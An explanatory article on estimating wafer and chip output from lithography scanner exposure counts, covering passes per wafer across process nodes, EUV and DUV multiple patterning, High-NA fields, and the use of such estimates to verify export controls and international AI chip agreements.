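# Estimating wafer and chip output from lithography scanner exposure counts

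## What does a scanner count, and how could the count reveal chip output?

Computer chips begin as blank discs of silicon called wafers. A chip factory, or fab, builds dozens or hundreds of chips on each wafer at once by printing patterns on top of one another with a machine called a lithography scanner. An advanced wafer goes through scanners dozens of times before it is finished. A record of those passes can therefore help estimate how many wafers the fab processed and, with a few more numbers, how many chips it made.

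Analysts of export controls would like to estimate chip output from exposure counts, and so would researchers who design international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), since AI developers depend on chips that only a handful of fabs can produce. The calculation is short, but its inputs are hard to determine. The word "exposure" adds some difficulty because it can mean two things whose counts differ by a factor of 80 or more.

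### One trip through the scanner

ASML, the Dutch scanner maker, describes scanners as projection systems. Light shines through a plate called a mask (or reticle), which carries the pattern at four times its final size. Optics shrink the image and focus it onto the wafer, which the fab has coated with a light-sensitive film called resist.

An engineering paper on the machine's controls, *Photolithography Control System* (2024), gives the order of events. The scanner loads a wafer onto a moving stage and aligns it to the mask, so that the new pattern lands exactly on the patterns already there. It then levels the wafer, because the image stays sharp only within a very shallow range of heights. During the exposure the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions, so that the image sweeps across one rectangle of the wafer. That rectangle is a field, or shot, and on a standard scanner it measures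 at most 26 by 33 mm. The stage then shifts the wafer and the scanner prints the same mask again next to the first field, and so on until fields cover the whole disc. Then the wafer comes out. One wafer, exposed once across its whole surface, makes one pass. (Most current machines have two stages, so they can measure one wafer while they expose another.)

At this point the wafer carries only an image in resist. Other machines wash away part of the resist, etch the material underneath or implant ions into it, deposit new films and polish the surface flat. The fab then coats the wafer again and sends it back for the next mask. The wafer keeps returning because the fab has to turn each pattern into a physical structure before printing the one above. According to ASML's *How microchips are made*, manufacturing involves hundreds of steps and can take up to four months.

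Each wafer passes through several scanners, so the full record of its exposures is spread across their logs. Fabs print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which use 13.5 nm light, and the rest with various deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners. ASML expects fabs to need both types for many years.

### Fields, passes, layers, masks and wafers

ASML writes that making a chip takes 100 or more repetitions of the printing process. These repetitions are separate passes, spread over months. *What is ASML?*, a popular explainer by Pulse-Z, describes an EUV machine printing the same design 100 times on a wafer in 18 seconds, which is the number of fields exposed in a single pass. Both figures are reasonable. At 100 passes of 100 fields each, a single wafer accounts for 10,000 field exposures.

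A layer is one patterned level of the chip. In the simplest case, each layer takes one pass with one mask, so the numbers of layers, masks and passes per wafer are equal, which is probably why people use the words interchangeably. The numbers differ when a layer has features too small for one exposure and the fab prints it in several passes.

Suppose a fab makes 10 wafers of one product. The chip has four layers, and one of them needs two passes, each with a different mask. Each pass prints 80 fields.

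| Unit | What it is | Tally for the toy fab |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | one patterned level of the chip | 4 |
| Mask | the plate that carries the pattern for one exposure | 5 |
| Wafer | one silicon disc | 10 |
| Pass | one wafer exposed once across its whole surface | 50 |
| Field | the area printed by one scan of the mask | 4,000 |

The chip's design determines the layer and mask counts, which would stay at 4 and 5 even if the fab made a million wafers. The wafer, pass and field counts grow with production, and an inspector could estimate output from any of them if it is labeled correctly. Someone who mistook the 4,000 fields for passes and divided by five would conclude that the fab had made 800 wafers instead of 10.

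Converting a field count into a pass count requires knowing the field size. A standard 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, about 82 times that of a full 26 by 33 mm field. Real counts can be higher because scanners also print fields that hang over the wafer's edge. If the fab switches to a product with a 20 by 30 mm field, the wafer's area equals about 118 fields, so the field count rises by 43 percent while the number of passes stays the same. The pass is the better unit because the pass count doesn't depend on field size.

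A field can contain one chip or several. A very large AI chip can fill almost the whole field, while a mask for a phone processor carries several copies of the design side by side.

Published figures for the number of trips per wafer are similarly inconsistent. ASML gives up to 100 layers on one page and 100 or more repetitions on another. *Photolithography Control System* gives up to 30 image layers, which probably applies to simpler chips. A forecasting paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), assumes about 20 steps but counts only the EUV ones. The true number depends on the process node (the named generation of manufacturing process, such as 7 nm or 3 nm), and dividing by any of these figures requires checking which passes it includes.

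### From passes to chips

Two lines of arithmetic connect the log to the output:

*product wafers = (logged passes − passes that add no output) ÷ passes per wafer*

*working chips = finished wafers × dies per wafer × die yield*

A die is one chip on the wafer before packaging, and die yield is the share of dies on a finished wafer that work. Passes that add no output include repeat exposures after a bad print, test wafers, development work on future products, and passes on wafers that the fab later scraps. Subtracting the scrapped wafers' passes makes the product wafers in the upper line equal to the finished wafers in the lower line. An analyst can instead leave those passes in and multiply by line yield, the share of started wafers that are finished, but the result is slightly low because a wafer scrapped halfway has used only half its passes. Subtracting the passes and also multiplying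 by line yield counts the loss twice.

In a made-up example, a fab's scanners log 1,000,000 passes in a month, of which 100,000 add no output. Each product wafer needs 90 passes. That gives 900,000 ÷ 90 = 10,000 wafers. If each wafer holds 60 large AI dies and half of them work, the fab made 300,000 working chips.

Some inputs affect the estimate more than others. If each wafer needed 80 passes instead of 90, the same log would imply 11,250 wafers, an eighth more. If 150,000 passes were wasted instead of 100,000, the wafer count would drop by less than 6 percent. A die yield of 60 percent instead of 50 would raise the chip count by a fifth, to 360,000.

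Two of the inputs, the number of passes and dies per wafer, are physical facts that an outsider could in principle establish. Passes are events in a machine that can be counted. Dies per wafer can be calculated from the dimensions of the wafer and the die, and anyone who buys the chip can open the package and measure the die. Die yield and the share of wasted passes are a fab's trade secrets. Passes per wafer is partly secret too, because a laboratory can slice a finished chip and count its levels but can't reliably tell from the slice how many passes each level took.

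Several of these numbers also vary by product, even within one fab. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis on Bosch's plant in Reutlingen, charts the layer counts of the plant's 50 most common product types and notes that the count depends on the product's technology. Reutlingen is not a leading-edge fab, but the same applies to those that are. The 900,000 useful passes above could be 10,000 wafers at 90 passes each or 15,000 wafers at 60 passes each, so the total alone is not enough to determine the number of wafers.

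A wafer can spend months in the fab, so some of the passes logged in March belong to wafers that will come out in May. This cancels out when production is steady, but not when a fab is ramping up. A new fab could log hundreds of thousands of passes before it finished a single wafer. A month's log measures work done, in units of whole wafers, and the match with finished wafers improves as the period gets longer.

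The formula also works on a subset of passes, as long as passes per wafer refers to the same subset. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* contains an example for EUV alone. An EUV scanner handles about 160 wafers an hour and runs 84 percent of the time, and a wafer needs about 20 EUV passes, so the result is roughly 60,000 wafers per scanner per year. The calculation does not subtract wasted passes. It also uses a machine's assumed speed rather than a record of what the machine did, so it estimates what a scanner could produce.

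### Who wants the number

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Lithography Loophole* that US and allied controls have kept EUV scanners out of China but left a gap around older equipment, which Chinese chipmakers led by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) exploit. How much the gap matters depends on how many chips those fabs can make with DUV scanners. Export-control analysts can estimate this with the same conversion from exposures to chips, using a different set of passes.

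The larger demand comes from people who want states to be able to limit AI development by treaty and verify each other's compliance. Much of this work proposes controlling AI chips, because they are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. An early example is Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which describes a hypothetical agreement, modelled on nuclear inspections, under which states would declare their advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Helpfully, these accounts need only be good enough to reveal very large numbers of hidden or altered chips.

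*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to bound the number of chips it could produce. The paper gives no formula, but the calculation in the EUV example above gives a ceiling of about 600,000 wafers a year for a fab with ten EUV scanners. This capacity limit is the same whether the scanners are idle or running day and night, but an exposure log would show how much they were used.

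Later proposals include more monitoring but little more detail on method. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors check that fabs have the capacity they claim and are not running unauthorised production. They rate this as feasible within a year, using human inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. They write that there are many approaches to tracking chip production and "we leave them to future work". *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett et al., 2025) has only a sentence or two on inspections to confirm that a fab does not exceed a maximum number of chips.

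*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) goes further and proposes production quotas for AI chips, modeled on those the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances. Chipmakers would record each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, which regulators would compare with factory output and shipping data. Because the quota is in chips and the ledger is in wafers, converting between them would require the number of dies per wafer and the die yield. Regulators could also check the ledger against scanner exposure logs, because a wafer left out of the ledger still needs all its lithography passes.

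The most detailed legal text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its Article VI would start monitoring at fabrication and halt AI chip production at any facility where tracking is not feasible. The treaty would also let its governing council cap total annual production of AI chips, so that no state can stockpile them and then withdraw. It leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not yet been written. Scher and colleagues note that the same processes also make smartphone chips, and that the finished chips are easy to tell apart. However, a plain total of scanner passes does not distinguish phone wafers from AI wafers.

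*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals in a table. Six include chip production tracking, three include fab inspections, and two include production caps. The table doesn't mark fab inspections for either proposal with caps, although Al Ramiah and colleagues do discuss physical audits. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the production side of the problem solvable today, largely because an authority could shut down any fab it could not track.

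None of these passages on fabs contains a worked conversion from scanner activity to a number of chips. That is understandable, since the texts survey dozens of measures at once, but a cap on production is hard to enforce without a way to count output. An exposure log would also cover only the scanners that inspectors know about, and Wasil and colleagues list concealed manufacturing capacity as the obvious way to evade fab inspections.

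In the round-number example above, a 10 percent error in estimating one fab's output is 30,000 chips a month. If each chip is about as powerful as Nvidia's H100 AI chip, that is enough to fill three data centres of about 10 megawatts, which hold roughly 10,000 H100s each. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about that size but may miss smaller ones.

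## How many passes does a wafer need at each process node?

Chipmakers rarely publish the number of passes each wafer needs, so public figures come from a few conference papers, many trade press articles and the models of a small group of analysts. TSMC's original 7 nm process used no EUV. A 3 nm wafer takes about 20 EUV passes, and Samsung's 2 nm process reportedly takes somewhere in the high 20s. Counting both EUV and DUV, a 5 nm or 3 nm wafer needs roughly 70 to 80 passes. The sources agree on this broad picture, but they differ enough on the details to change a wafer estimate by 10 to 30 percent.

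### EUV passes from 7 nm to 2 nm

TSMC's second 7 nm process, N7+, has up to four EUV layers, according to van Gerven's *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature* and Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*. TSMC's *Excellent power, performance and area benefit; proven process maturity* reports that N6, a later related process, uses more EUV layers than N7+, but doesn't give the number. For N5, van Gerven and AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* both give a maximum of 14.

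TSMC's own account of N5, presented in December 2019 at IEDM, a conference on transistor technology, is vaguer. According to *Details of TSMC's IEDM Presentation on N5* (McLellan, 2020), the paper contained so little detail that the organisers almost rejected it. It does state that N5 has more than 10 layers that each take a single EUV exposure, which is consistent with 14 but also with 11.

TSMC has two quite different 3 nm processes with similar names. *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) gives about 25 EUV layers for the original, called N3 or N3B, and 19 for its replacement, N3E. Patel and Ahmad, who write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, expected most customers, including Nvidia and AMD, to use N3E. TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024), citing AnandTech, also gives up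 to 25 for the original N3. In a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel gave round numbers of about 70 masks for a 3 nm wafer, 20 of them EUV. He did not name the version, but 20 is close to the figure for N3E.

According to the Korean trade outlet TheElec, as cited by TrendForce, Samsung uses 20 EUV mask layers at 3 nm and 30 percent more at 2 nm. TheElec also puts the 2 nm count in the late 20s, which doesn't quite match, since 30 percent more than 20 is 26. It expects more than 30 layers for Samsung's 1.4 nm process. TSMC has given no comparable number for N2, its 2 nm process.

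AI chips also need large amounts of DRAM, a computer's working memory, and DRAM wafers take far fewer EUV passes. TheElec reports up to seven EUV layers in the sixth generation of Samsung's 10 nm-class DRAM and five in SK hynix's. Patel's rough total of EUV passes for all the chips in a one-gigawatt data centre implies just under five passes per DRAM wafer, if each 5 nm wafer takes 14. DRAM makers adopted EUV late. *Economics in the 3D Era*, a 2020 forecast by Jones of the cost-modelling firm IC Knowledge, dates its first use to the third 10 nm-class generation and expects more in each of the next three. According to *ASML Dilemma* (Patel, Koch and Graphein, 2023), Micron, the third large DRAM maker, was ahead of Samsung and SK hynix on density at the end of 2023 without using EUV. EUV exposure counts would miss all the wafers from such a fab.

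Fewer people have estimated the total number of masks, including DUV masks. For N5, McLellan estimated about 75 and cites a cost model by Jones that gives about 70, while SemiAnalysis estimates about 81 for a modern 5 nm design. TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* says only that N6 has fewer masks than N7.

| Process | EUV count per wafer | Total masks per wafer | Source and its kind |
|---|---|---|---|
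| TSMC N7 | none | more than N5 | Tom's Hardware (press); TSMC's paper, through McLellan (chipmaker) |
| TSMC N7+ | up to 4 | – | van Gerven, Tom's Hardware (press) |
| TSMC N6 | more than N7+ | fewer than N7 | TSMC (chipmaker) |
| TSMC N5 | more than 10; up to 14 | about 70, 75 or 81 | EUV: TSMC's paper, through McLellan (chipmaker); van Gerven, AnandTech (press). Masks: Jones's model, McLellan, SemiAnalysis (analysts) |
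| TSMC N3 (N3B) | about 25 | – | Patel and Ahmad (analysts); TrendForce (press) |
| TSMC N3E | 19 | – | Patel and Ahmad (analysts) |
| 3 nm, version not named | 20 | about 70 | Patel (analyst) |
| Samsung 3 nm | 20 | – | TrendForce (press) |
| Samsung 2 nm | high 20s | – | TrendForce (press) |
| Samsung DRAM, sixth 10 nm-class generation | up to 7 | – | TrendForce (press) |
| SK hynix DRAM | 5 | – | TrendForce (press) |

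A dash marks a number that none of these sources gives. Not all the sources named in the table are independent. Patel's firm supplies nearly all the analysts' figures from N3 onward, and TrendForce relays the work of other outlets.

### Layers that take two passes

Most of these sources count "layers", and a layer can take more than one pass. A single exposure can only print lines down to a certain pitch, the centre-to-centre distance between neighbouring lines. *EUV Requirements Halved?* (Patel, Cozma and Ahmad, 2023) uses about 30 nm as the working limit for EUV, and Imec, a Belgian chip research centre, also expects to need several exposures below 30 nm. For finer pitches, the fab prints half the pattern with one mask and etches it, then coats the wafer again and prints the other half with a second mask.

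At N5, it hardly matters whether "up to 14" counts layers or passes. The tightest metal pitch is 28 nm, just under the single-exposure limit, and Patel and colleagues count one EUV multi-patterning step in the process. If the figure counts layers, the number of passes might be 15.

At 3 nm, the difference between layers and passes matters because several layers need a second pass. Patel and Ahmad give 25 "EUV layers" for N3B and 19 for N3E, but these are almost certainly counts of passes. They list six layers that TSMC switched from two exposures to one: the contacts, two levels of vias (the vertical connectors between wires) and the three lowest metal levels. That switch removes six passes without changing the number of layers, which matches the drop from 25 to 19.

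The match may be a coincidence. At IEDM in 2022, TSMC mentioned only three layers that went from double to single exposure. Three months after the N3E article, Patel and colleagues also used N3E's lowest metal level, with a pitch of about 23 nm, as an example of what double exposure can achieve, which is hard to reconcile with a single exposure for that level. The figure of 19 could be right even if the explanation is wrong. The number of passes for N3B is less certain. It is 25 if that figure counts passes, or 31 if it counts layers and six of them need two exposures.

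TheElec's phrase for Samsung, "mask layers", is less ambiguous, since a mask normally means one pass. Asking for the number of EUV masks in the set would leave less room for misunderstanding when collecting these figures.

### How many masks in total?

EUV scanner logs cover only about a quarter of the passes at 3 nm. An inspector who also has the DUV logs needs the total number of passes per wafer, and the evidence for that total is weaker than it appears from the three N5 figures.

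McLellan estimated the number of masks for N5 from a TSMC chart without a scale. The chart showed the number of masks for each process relative to TSMC's 16 nm process, with a separate area for the masks that EUV had made unnecessary. He reasoned that if more than 10 EUV layers each replace at least four masks with one, EUV saves at least 30. The area for the remaining masks looked about two and a half times as large as the area for the saved ones, so he estimated that N5 uses about 75 masks and would have needed over 100 without EUV.

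The weak point in McLellan's estimate is the assumption that each EUV layer replaces four masks. TSMC's paper gives more than four, a diagram in the same paper shows five, and the speaker said more than three. With 10 EUV layers, McLellan's arithmetic gives a total of 50 if each layer replaces three masks and 100 if each replaces five. His result is believable mainly because Jones got about 70 with a different method, a model of what each process costs.

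Imec's simulated factory, imec.netzero, provides a check that doesn't depend on TSMC's charts. Imec (2025) describes it as representative of a generic high-volume manufacturer. It estimates the energy, water and chemicals that a wafer consumes, which requires a process flow that includes every lithography step. *Enabling climate aware process development for IC chip manufacturing* (Gallagher) plots the resulting mask layers for processes from 28 nm down to A14, the 1.4 nm generation, on a scale that ends at 120. All the estimates for N5 are well below 120, and so is the rough figure of 100 layers that *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share* (Patel and Koch, 2025) gives for Intel's 14A process. ASML's "100 or more" repetitions therefore looks high for a 5 nm or 3 nm wafer and about right for nodes after 2 nm.

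In *The Environmental effect of IC Chip Manufacturing*, Firrincieli uses the imec model to compare two ways of making the lowest wiring of a 7 nm chip, one with DUV alone and one with EUV. The EUV version needs one exposure for the metal and one for the vias. It uses a third as many masks, so two EUV masks replace about six DUV masks, a ratio of three to one. The model's tightest metal pitch is 40 nm at 7 nm and 28 nm at 5 nm, where DUV would need still more exposures. TSMC's estimate of three to five DUV masks per EUV mask is therefore plausible, as is McLellan's choice of four.

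This supports the estimates but does not confirm them. Imec warns that its modelled technologies do not represent any specific manufacturer's, and notes that several process routes lead to the same pitch and that not every foundry moved to EUV at 7 nm. Two companies' "7 nm" wafers can therefore differ by dozens of DUV passes.

Patel's figure of 70 masks at 3 nm seems oddly low next to his own firm's 81 at 5 nm. It could be correct, because N3E has about five more EUV passes than N5 and each can replace several DUV passes. But he was more likely rounding in conversation. He said "70 or so masks, 70 or so layers of lithography", treating masks and layers as the same thing.

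### Products that share a node

The totals differ partly because products on the same node do not all have the same number of masks. SemiAnalysis notes that a single fab may run dozens or hundreds of designs a year.

Chips made at the same node differ most obviously in their number of metal levels. Imec models a phone processor with 10 levels at 28 nm and 14 at 5 nm, but other products can have more or fewer. Each level usually takes one mask for the wires and one for the vias beneath them, so two extra levels would add four passes to a total of about 75, or about 5 percent. The number of passes also depends on transistor options. TSMC offers N5 customers up to seven threshold voltages (the voltage at which a transistor switches on) for each type of transistor, and a design that uses fewer can generally skip some masks.

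Nearly all of this variation is in the number of DUV passes. A chip has more than a dozen metal levels, but only the lowest few are dense enough to need EUV, so extra wiring on top adds DUV passes without changing the EUV count. This is a good reason to estimate leading-edge wafer output from EUV passes where possible, even though dividing by a smaller number of passes per wafer looks riskier.

### The count falls as a node matures

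Chipmakers keep working on a process after launch, partly to remove masks, because each mask costs money, takes time and adds a chance of defects. N6 has fewer masks than N7. According to Patel and Ahmad, N4, which belongs to the N5 family, has fewer masks than N5 and costs less per wafer. N3E uses about six fewer EUV passes than N3B. At 2 nm, SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC saved several EUV masks with a new way to pattern one of the densest metal levels, though how it works is unclear.

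Published pass counts usually date from a node's launch, but a log from three years later will include wafers that need fewer passes. An inspector who divides the log's exposures by the launch count will underestimate the number of wafers. The fab may also be making N5 and N4 wafers at the same time, because customers switch to N4 at different times. Some keep most of their N5 design, and others redo the logic to get a smaller chip.

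### High-NA EUV and its half-size fields

Newer High-NA scanners can lower the EUV count further. Their optics gather light over a wider range of angles, so they print finer patterns in one exposure. Patel and Koch describe a test at Intel in which a single High-NA exposure replaced three ordinary EUV exposures on a metal layer. The existing method for that layer takes more than 40 process steps in all. In IBM's analysis of similar layers, one High-NA exposure replaces three or four.

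The gain applies to few layers, because a High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as an ordinary one by IBM's figures, so it saves money only if it replaces at least three. Patel and Koch count about three such layers in Intel's 14A process. Going from three passes to one on each of them removes six passes, about 6 percent of a 100-pass wafer, or a fifth of the EUV passes if 14A needs about 30 of them, as Samsung's 1.4 nm process reportedly does. SemiAnalysis's *ASML Dilemma* article was less optimistic and found double exposure on ordinary EUV machines cheaper than High-NA until around 2030. By April 2025 Intel had exposed 30,000 wafers on its two High-NA machines, for development and testing rather than commercial products.

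High-NA scanners also change the exposure log because they print a field half as long, at most 26 by 16.5 mm. According to IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Lithography & Patterning* (2023), EUV masks reflect light well only over a limited range of angles, so the designers had to make the optics shrink the pattern by a factor of eight in the scanning direction instead of four, while the mask stayed the same size.

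It takes about 165 High-NA fields to equal the wafer's area, compared with 82 standard fields. Fabs will use High-NA for a few layers and standard scanners for the rest, so the same wafer will receive both kinds of field. For example, a wafer with 20 standard EUV passes and three High-NA passes receives about 2,135 fields. Dividing them all by 82 gives 26 passes instead of 23, an error of 13 percent. Converting each scanner's fields separately avoids this error.

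Large AI chips complicate the count because a chip longer than 16.5 mm does not fit in a High-NA field. The fab has to print it in two halves, with two masks, and join the patterns. Intel and ASML said in 2025 that this stitching carries no penalty, but Patel and Koch doubt that chip designers will readily accept it, and the IEEE roadmap suggests that some will use packages of several smaller chips instead. Each mask prints only half the wafer's surface, so a stitched layer is one pass, although a log with one entry for each pairing of wafer and mask would show two. Double-length masks would restore the full-size field, but ASML has indicated that they might not arrive until early in the next decade.

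### Pattern shaping

Chipmakers can also avoid second exposures by stretching patterns after the scanner prints them. In early 2023 the American equipment maker Applied Materials announced Sculpta, a separate machine that does this. The fab exposes the wafer once and etches the pattern into the top coatings. Sculpta then sweeps a ribbon of plasma across the wafer at an angle of up to 70 degrees from vertical, which removes material from the ends of each opening and little from the sides. Applied Materials says the machine can lengthen a feature 20 times as much as it changes the width.

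Shaping is typically used for rows of slots whose ends should be very close together. One EUV exposure cannot print a small enough gap between two ends, so fabs usually print long lines first and then split them with a second mask. With shaping, the fab prints the slots far enough apart for one exposure and then stretches them towards each other, so the layer takes one pass instead of two. The first users planned to apply shaping to metal layers on a process due in volume production in late 2024 or 2025.

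The effect of pattern shaping on the pass count depends on how widely a chipmaker uses it. Applied Materials claimed that it could halve EUV use on some layers. Patel and colleagues estimated that a 2 nm-class process could have more than 10 EUV multi-patterning steps without it, but they added that shaping won't work everywhere. If a process has 28 EUV passes, 10 of which are second exposures, and shaping removes half of those second exposures, each wafer needs 23 passes, and the same number of logged exposures means 22 percent more wafers. The exposure log would show this change only as missing passes, so it would help an inspector to also ask for a list of the fab's etching equipment, and to look for Acrevia, a rival machine from Tokyo Electron.

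IBM found that it may be hard to print small enough gaps between line ends with one High-NA exposure, and suggested adding shaping to fix this. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec achieves new milestones in single patterning High NA EUV lithography* reports that imec has since printed lines at a 20 nm pitch with 13 nm gaps in one High-NA exposure, so some layers may not need shaping.

### What two passes in 20 are worth

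Suppose a fab's EUV scanners log 1,000,000 passes on product wafers, and the analyst believes each wafer takes 20 passes. The estimate is then 50,000 wafers. If the true number is 18 passes, the fab made about 55,600 wafers, or 11 percent more, and if it is 22, the fab made about 45,500, or 9 percent fewer. At 60 large dies per wafer, half of them working, the range is 1.36 to 1.67 million working chips, with a central estimate of 1.5 million.

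Mistaking one version of a node for another causes a larger error than using an imprecise pass count for the right version. The same log gives 40,000 wafers at 25 passes, the N3B figure, and 52,600 at 19, the N3E figure. If the version is uncertain, an inspector enforcing a cap should divide by the lowest plausible count, because that gives the largest number of wafers the log could allow.

Miscounting EUV passes by two matters less as the number of passes grows. At 28 passes, two more or fewer changes the wafer estimate by 7 or 8 percent. N7+ has at most four EUV passes, and a true figure of two instead of four would double the estimate. An error of two in a total mask count of 70 is only about 3 percent, but nobody outside the fab knows the total that precisely. Published totals for N5 range from 70 to 81, a difference that changes the estimate by 16 percent.

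For a 7 nm wafer made without any EUV, the DUV passes are all there is to count.

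## How does multiple patterning with DUV scanners change the count?

A DUV immersion scanner cannot print lines at a pitch much below 80 nm. The tightest wires have a pitch of 40 nm on TSMC's 7 nm process and 28 nm on its 5 nm process, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*. To make such layers without EUV, a fab has to build up the pattern in several steps, called multiple patterning. A fab can make lines with a pitch four times finer from a single exposure, so the number of scanner passes does not rise in proportion. Most of the extra passes cut those lines into separate wires.

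The 80 nm limit comes from optics. The smallest half-pitch a scanner can print is k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture, where numerical aperture measures how wide an angle of light the lens collects and k1 is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25. With 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35, the smallest half-pitch is about 36 nm, or a pitch of about 71 nm. Chipmakers stop a little short of that, and Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices* puts the limit at a half-pitch of 40 nm, which is an 80 nm pitch.

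### Splitting the pattern between masks

One method, also used for the finest EUV layers, is litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE). The fab prints and etches half of the pattern, then the other half with a second mask. For wires at a 40 nm pitch, each mask carries every other wire, 80 nm apart. Each further split adds a mask, a pass and an etch, so a three-way split takes three passes.

The weakness of LELE is alignment. If the wires and the gaps between them are 20 nm wide, a second exposure that lands 3 nm to one side leaves gaps of 17 and 23 nm, and every extra split adds another chance of error. An analysis on the industry forum SemiWiki describes self-aligned LELE, a variant in which the fab coats the sides of the first set of wires with a thin film that keeps the second set at a fixed distance. This variant still takes one pass per set.

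### Multiplying lines without the scanner

Self-aligned double and quadruple patterning (SADP and SAQP) use deposition and etching to make the extra lines. Imec's *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL* describes the steps for a metal layer with a pitch of 32 nm:

1. An immersion scanner prints "core" lines at a pitch of 128 nm.
2. The fab deposits an even film over everything, including the sides of the lines.
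3. It etches straight down, which clears the film from the tops of the lines and the floor between them but leaves it on the sides.
4. It removes the core lines. Each one leaves behind two thin walls, called spacers, so the pitch is now 64 nm.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with the spacers as the new core lines, which brings the pitch down to 32 nm.

A fab that stops after step 4 has done double patterning. Whether it stops there or continues, the wafer passes through the scanner once. To get the same 32 nm pitch lines with litho-etch alone, the fab would have to print four interleaved sets at a 128 nm pitch, or three if it tightened the pitch of each exposure to 96 nm.

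The spacers form long unbroken lines, but a chip's wires have to stop and start, so the fab adds cut masks (or block masks) to mark where lines should end. The breaks can be tiny and too close together for one immersion exposure to print them all, so the fab splits them between several masks, with three needed in imec's all-immersion flow.

| Way of making one metal layer at 32 nm pitch | Immersion passes | EUV passes | Total |
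|---|---|---|---|
| Litho-etch, four interleaved sets | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| SAQP lines, three immersion block masks | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| SAQP lines, one EUV block mask | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One EUV exposure | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both all-immersion methods total four exposures, which probably explains some of the confusion. SemiAnalysis describes SAQP as four layers of lithography that the fab has to align, which is wrong for the lines but about right for the finished layer. The usual names for multiple patterning also mislead at smaller nodes. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi Patterning Problems Grow* describes immersion as needing double patterning at 16 and 14 nm, quadruple at 7 nm and perhaps octuple at 5 nm, but a fab using spacers would need far fewer than eight exposures for most 5 nm layers.

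Spacers also add many process steps that scanner logs don't record. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec pushes the limits of EUV lithography single exposure* reports imec's estimate that the mixed immersion-EUV route needs roughly 60 percent fewer process steps than the all-immersion route, and a single EUV exposure roughly 80 percent fewer. In the table above, these routes reduce passes by 50 and 75 percent, respectively.

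The number of cut passes depends on the wiring design. With SADP, every break needs a cut, wide or narrow. Self-aligned LELE needs two passes for the lines, but the fab can draw wide breaks directly on those masks, so only narrow breaks need a cut mask. At the same pitch, a layer with few narrow breaks takes three passes with self-aligned LELE (two for lines and one for cuts), while a layer with many might take four with SADP (one for lines and three for cuts).

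### What EUV saves on a 7 nm wafer

Imec calls the platform for its 32 nm example iN7, but says the wiring corresponds to the 5 nm process of a foundry (a company, such as TSMC or SMIC, that makes chips for other companies). At a foundry's 7 nm, the 40 nm pitch needs only double patterning. This doesn't reduce the number of exposures for the lines, because SADP and SAQP both start from a single exposure.

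The same holds for the transistors' fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current. McLellan (2014), in *Imec's Process Secret Decoder Ring*, reports that imec's 10 nm flow without EUV used double patterning for the fins and one cut exposure, for a total of two passes. Its 7 nm flow used quadruple patterning and split the cut between two exposures, which raised the total to three. In imec's alternative 7 nm flow, EUV replaced almost all the block and cut masks.

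Before 7 nm chips reached production, ASML counted 34 lithography steps at 7 nm with immersion and 9 with EUV, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Estimates of the total steps per wafer are far higher, so ASML was almost certainly counting only the layers on which the two technologies compete. On those layers, one EUV pass replaces 3.8 immersion passes on average. That is consistent with imec's simulated factory, where one EUV pass replaces about three immersion passes, and with TSMC's range of three to five.

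7 nm processes with EUV replaced only some of the 34 immersion passes. TSMC's N7+ has at most four EUV layers. At ASML's ratio, they would replace about 15 immersion passes and leave about 19, so the critical layers would need about 23 passes in all. Mark Phillips, Intel's head of lithography hardware, told Semiconductor Engineering that EUV had to replace at least three immersion masks, plus other steps, to be cost effective. This gave chipmakers a reason to start with the layers that saved the most, so the ratio would probably be lower for layers that switched later.

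### Over 60 layers or more than 80 steps?

Two published counts for a 7 nm wafer made without EUV seem to conflict. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) write in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that SMIC's process has over 60 lithography layers, about 40 of them critical. AEI writes that a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that a fab with older DUV tools must double or quadruple the dozen or so most critical layers.

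Patel and colleagues count 40 critical layers and AEI counts a dozen mostly because they define "layer" differently. Patel and colleagues mean one pass. They quote a scanner's speed as 330 layers an hour, which makes sense only if each layer is one wafer exposed once. AEI means a level of the chip. At two to four passes each, a dozen levels need 24 to 48 passes, a range that includes both the 40 from Patel and colleagues and ASML's 34.

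The analysis on SemiWiki allows a rough check of the 40-pass total. It infers the number of exposures from images of the wiring in chips made on N+2, SMIC's second 7 nm process. The two lowest metal levels appear to take four passes each and the next two take three each, for a total of 14, excluding the vias between levels, which can need a similar number of masks. If the vias take another 14 passes and the fins take three, as in imec's flow, about nine of the 40 remain for the gates and contacts. That is plausible, though SemiWiki's figures are one analyst's reading of images.

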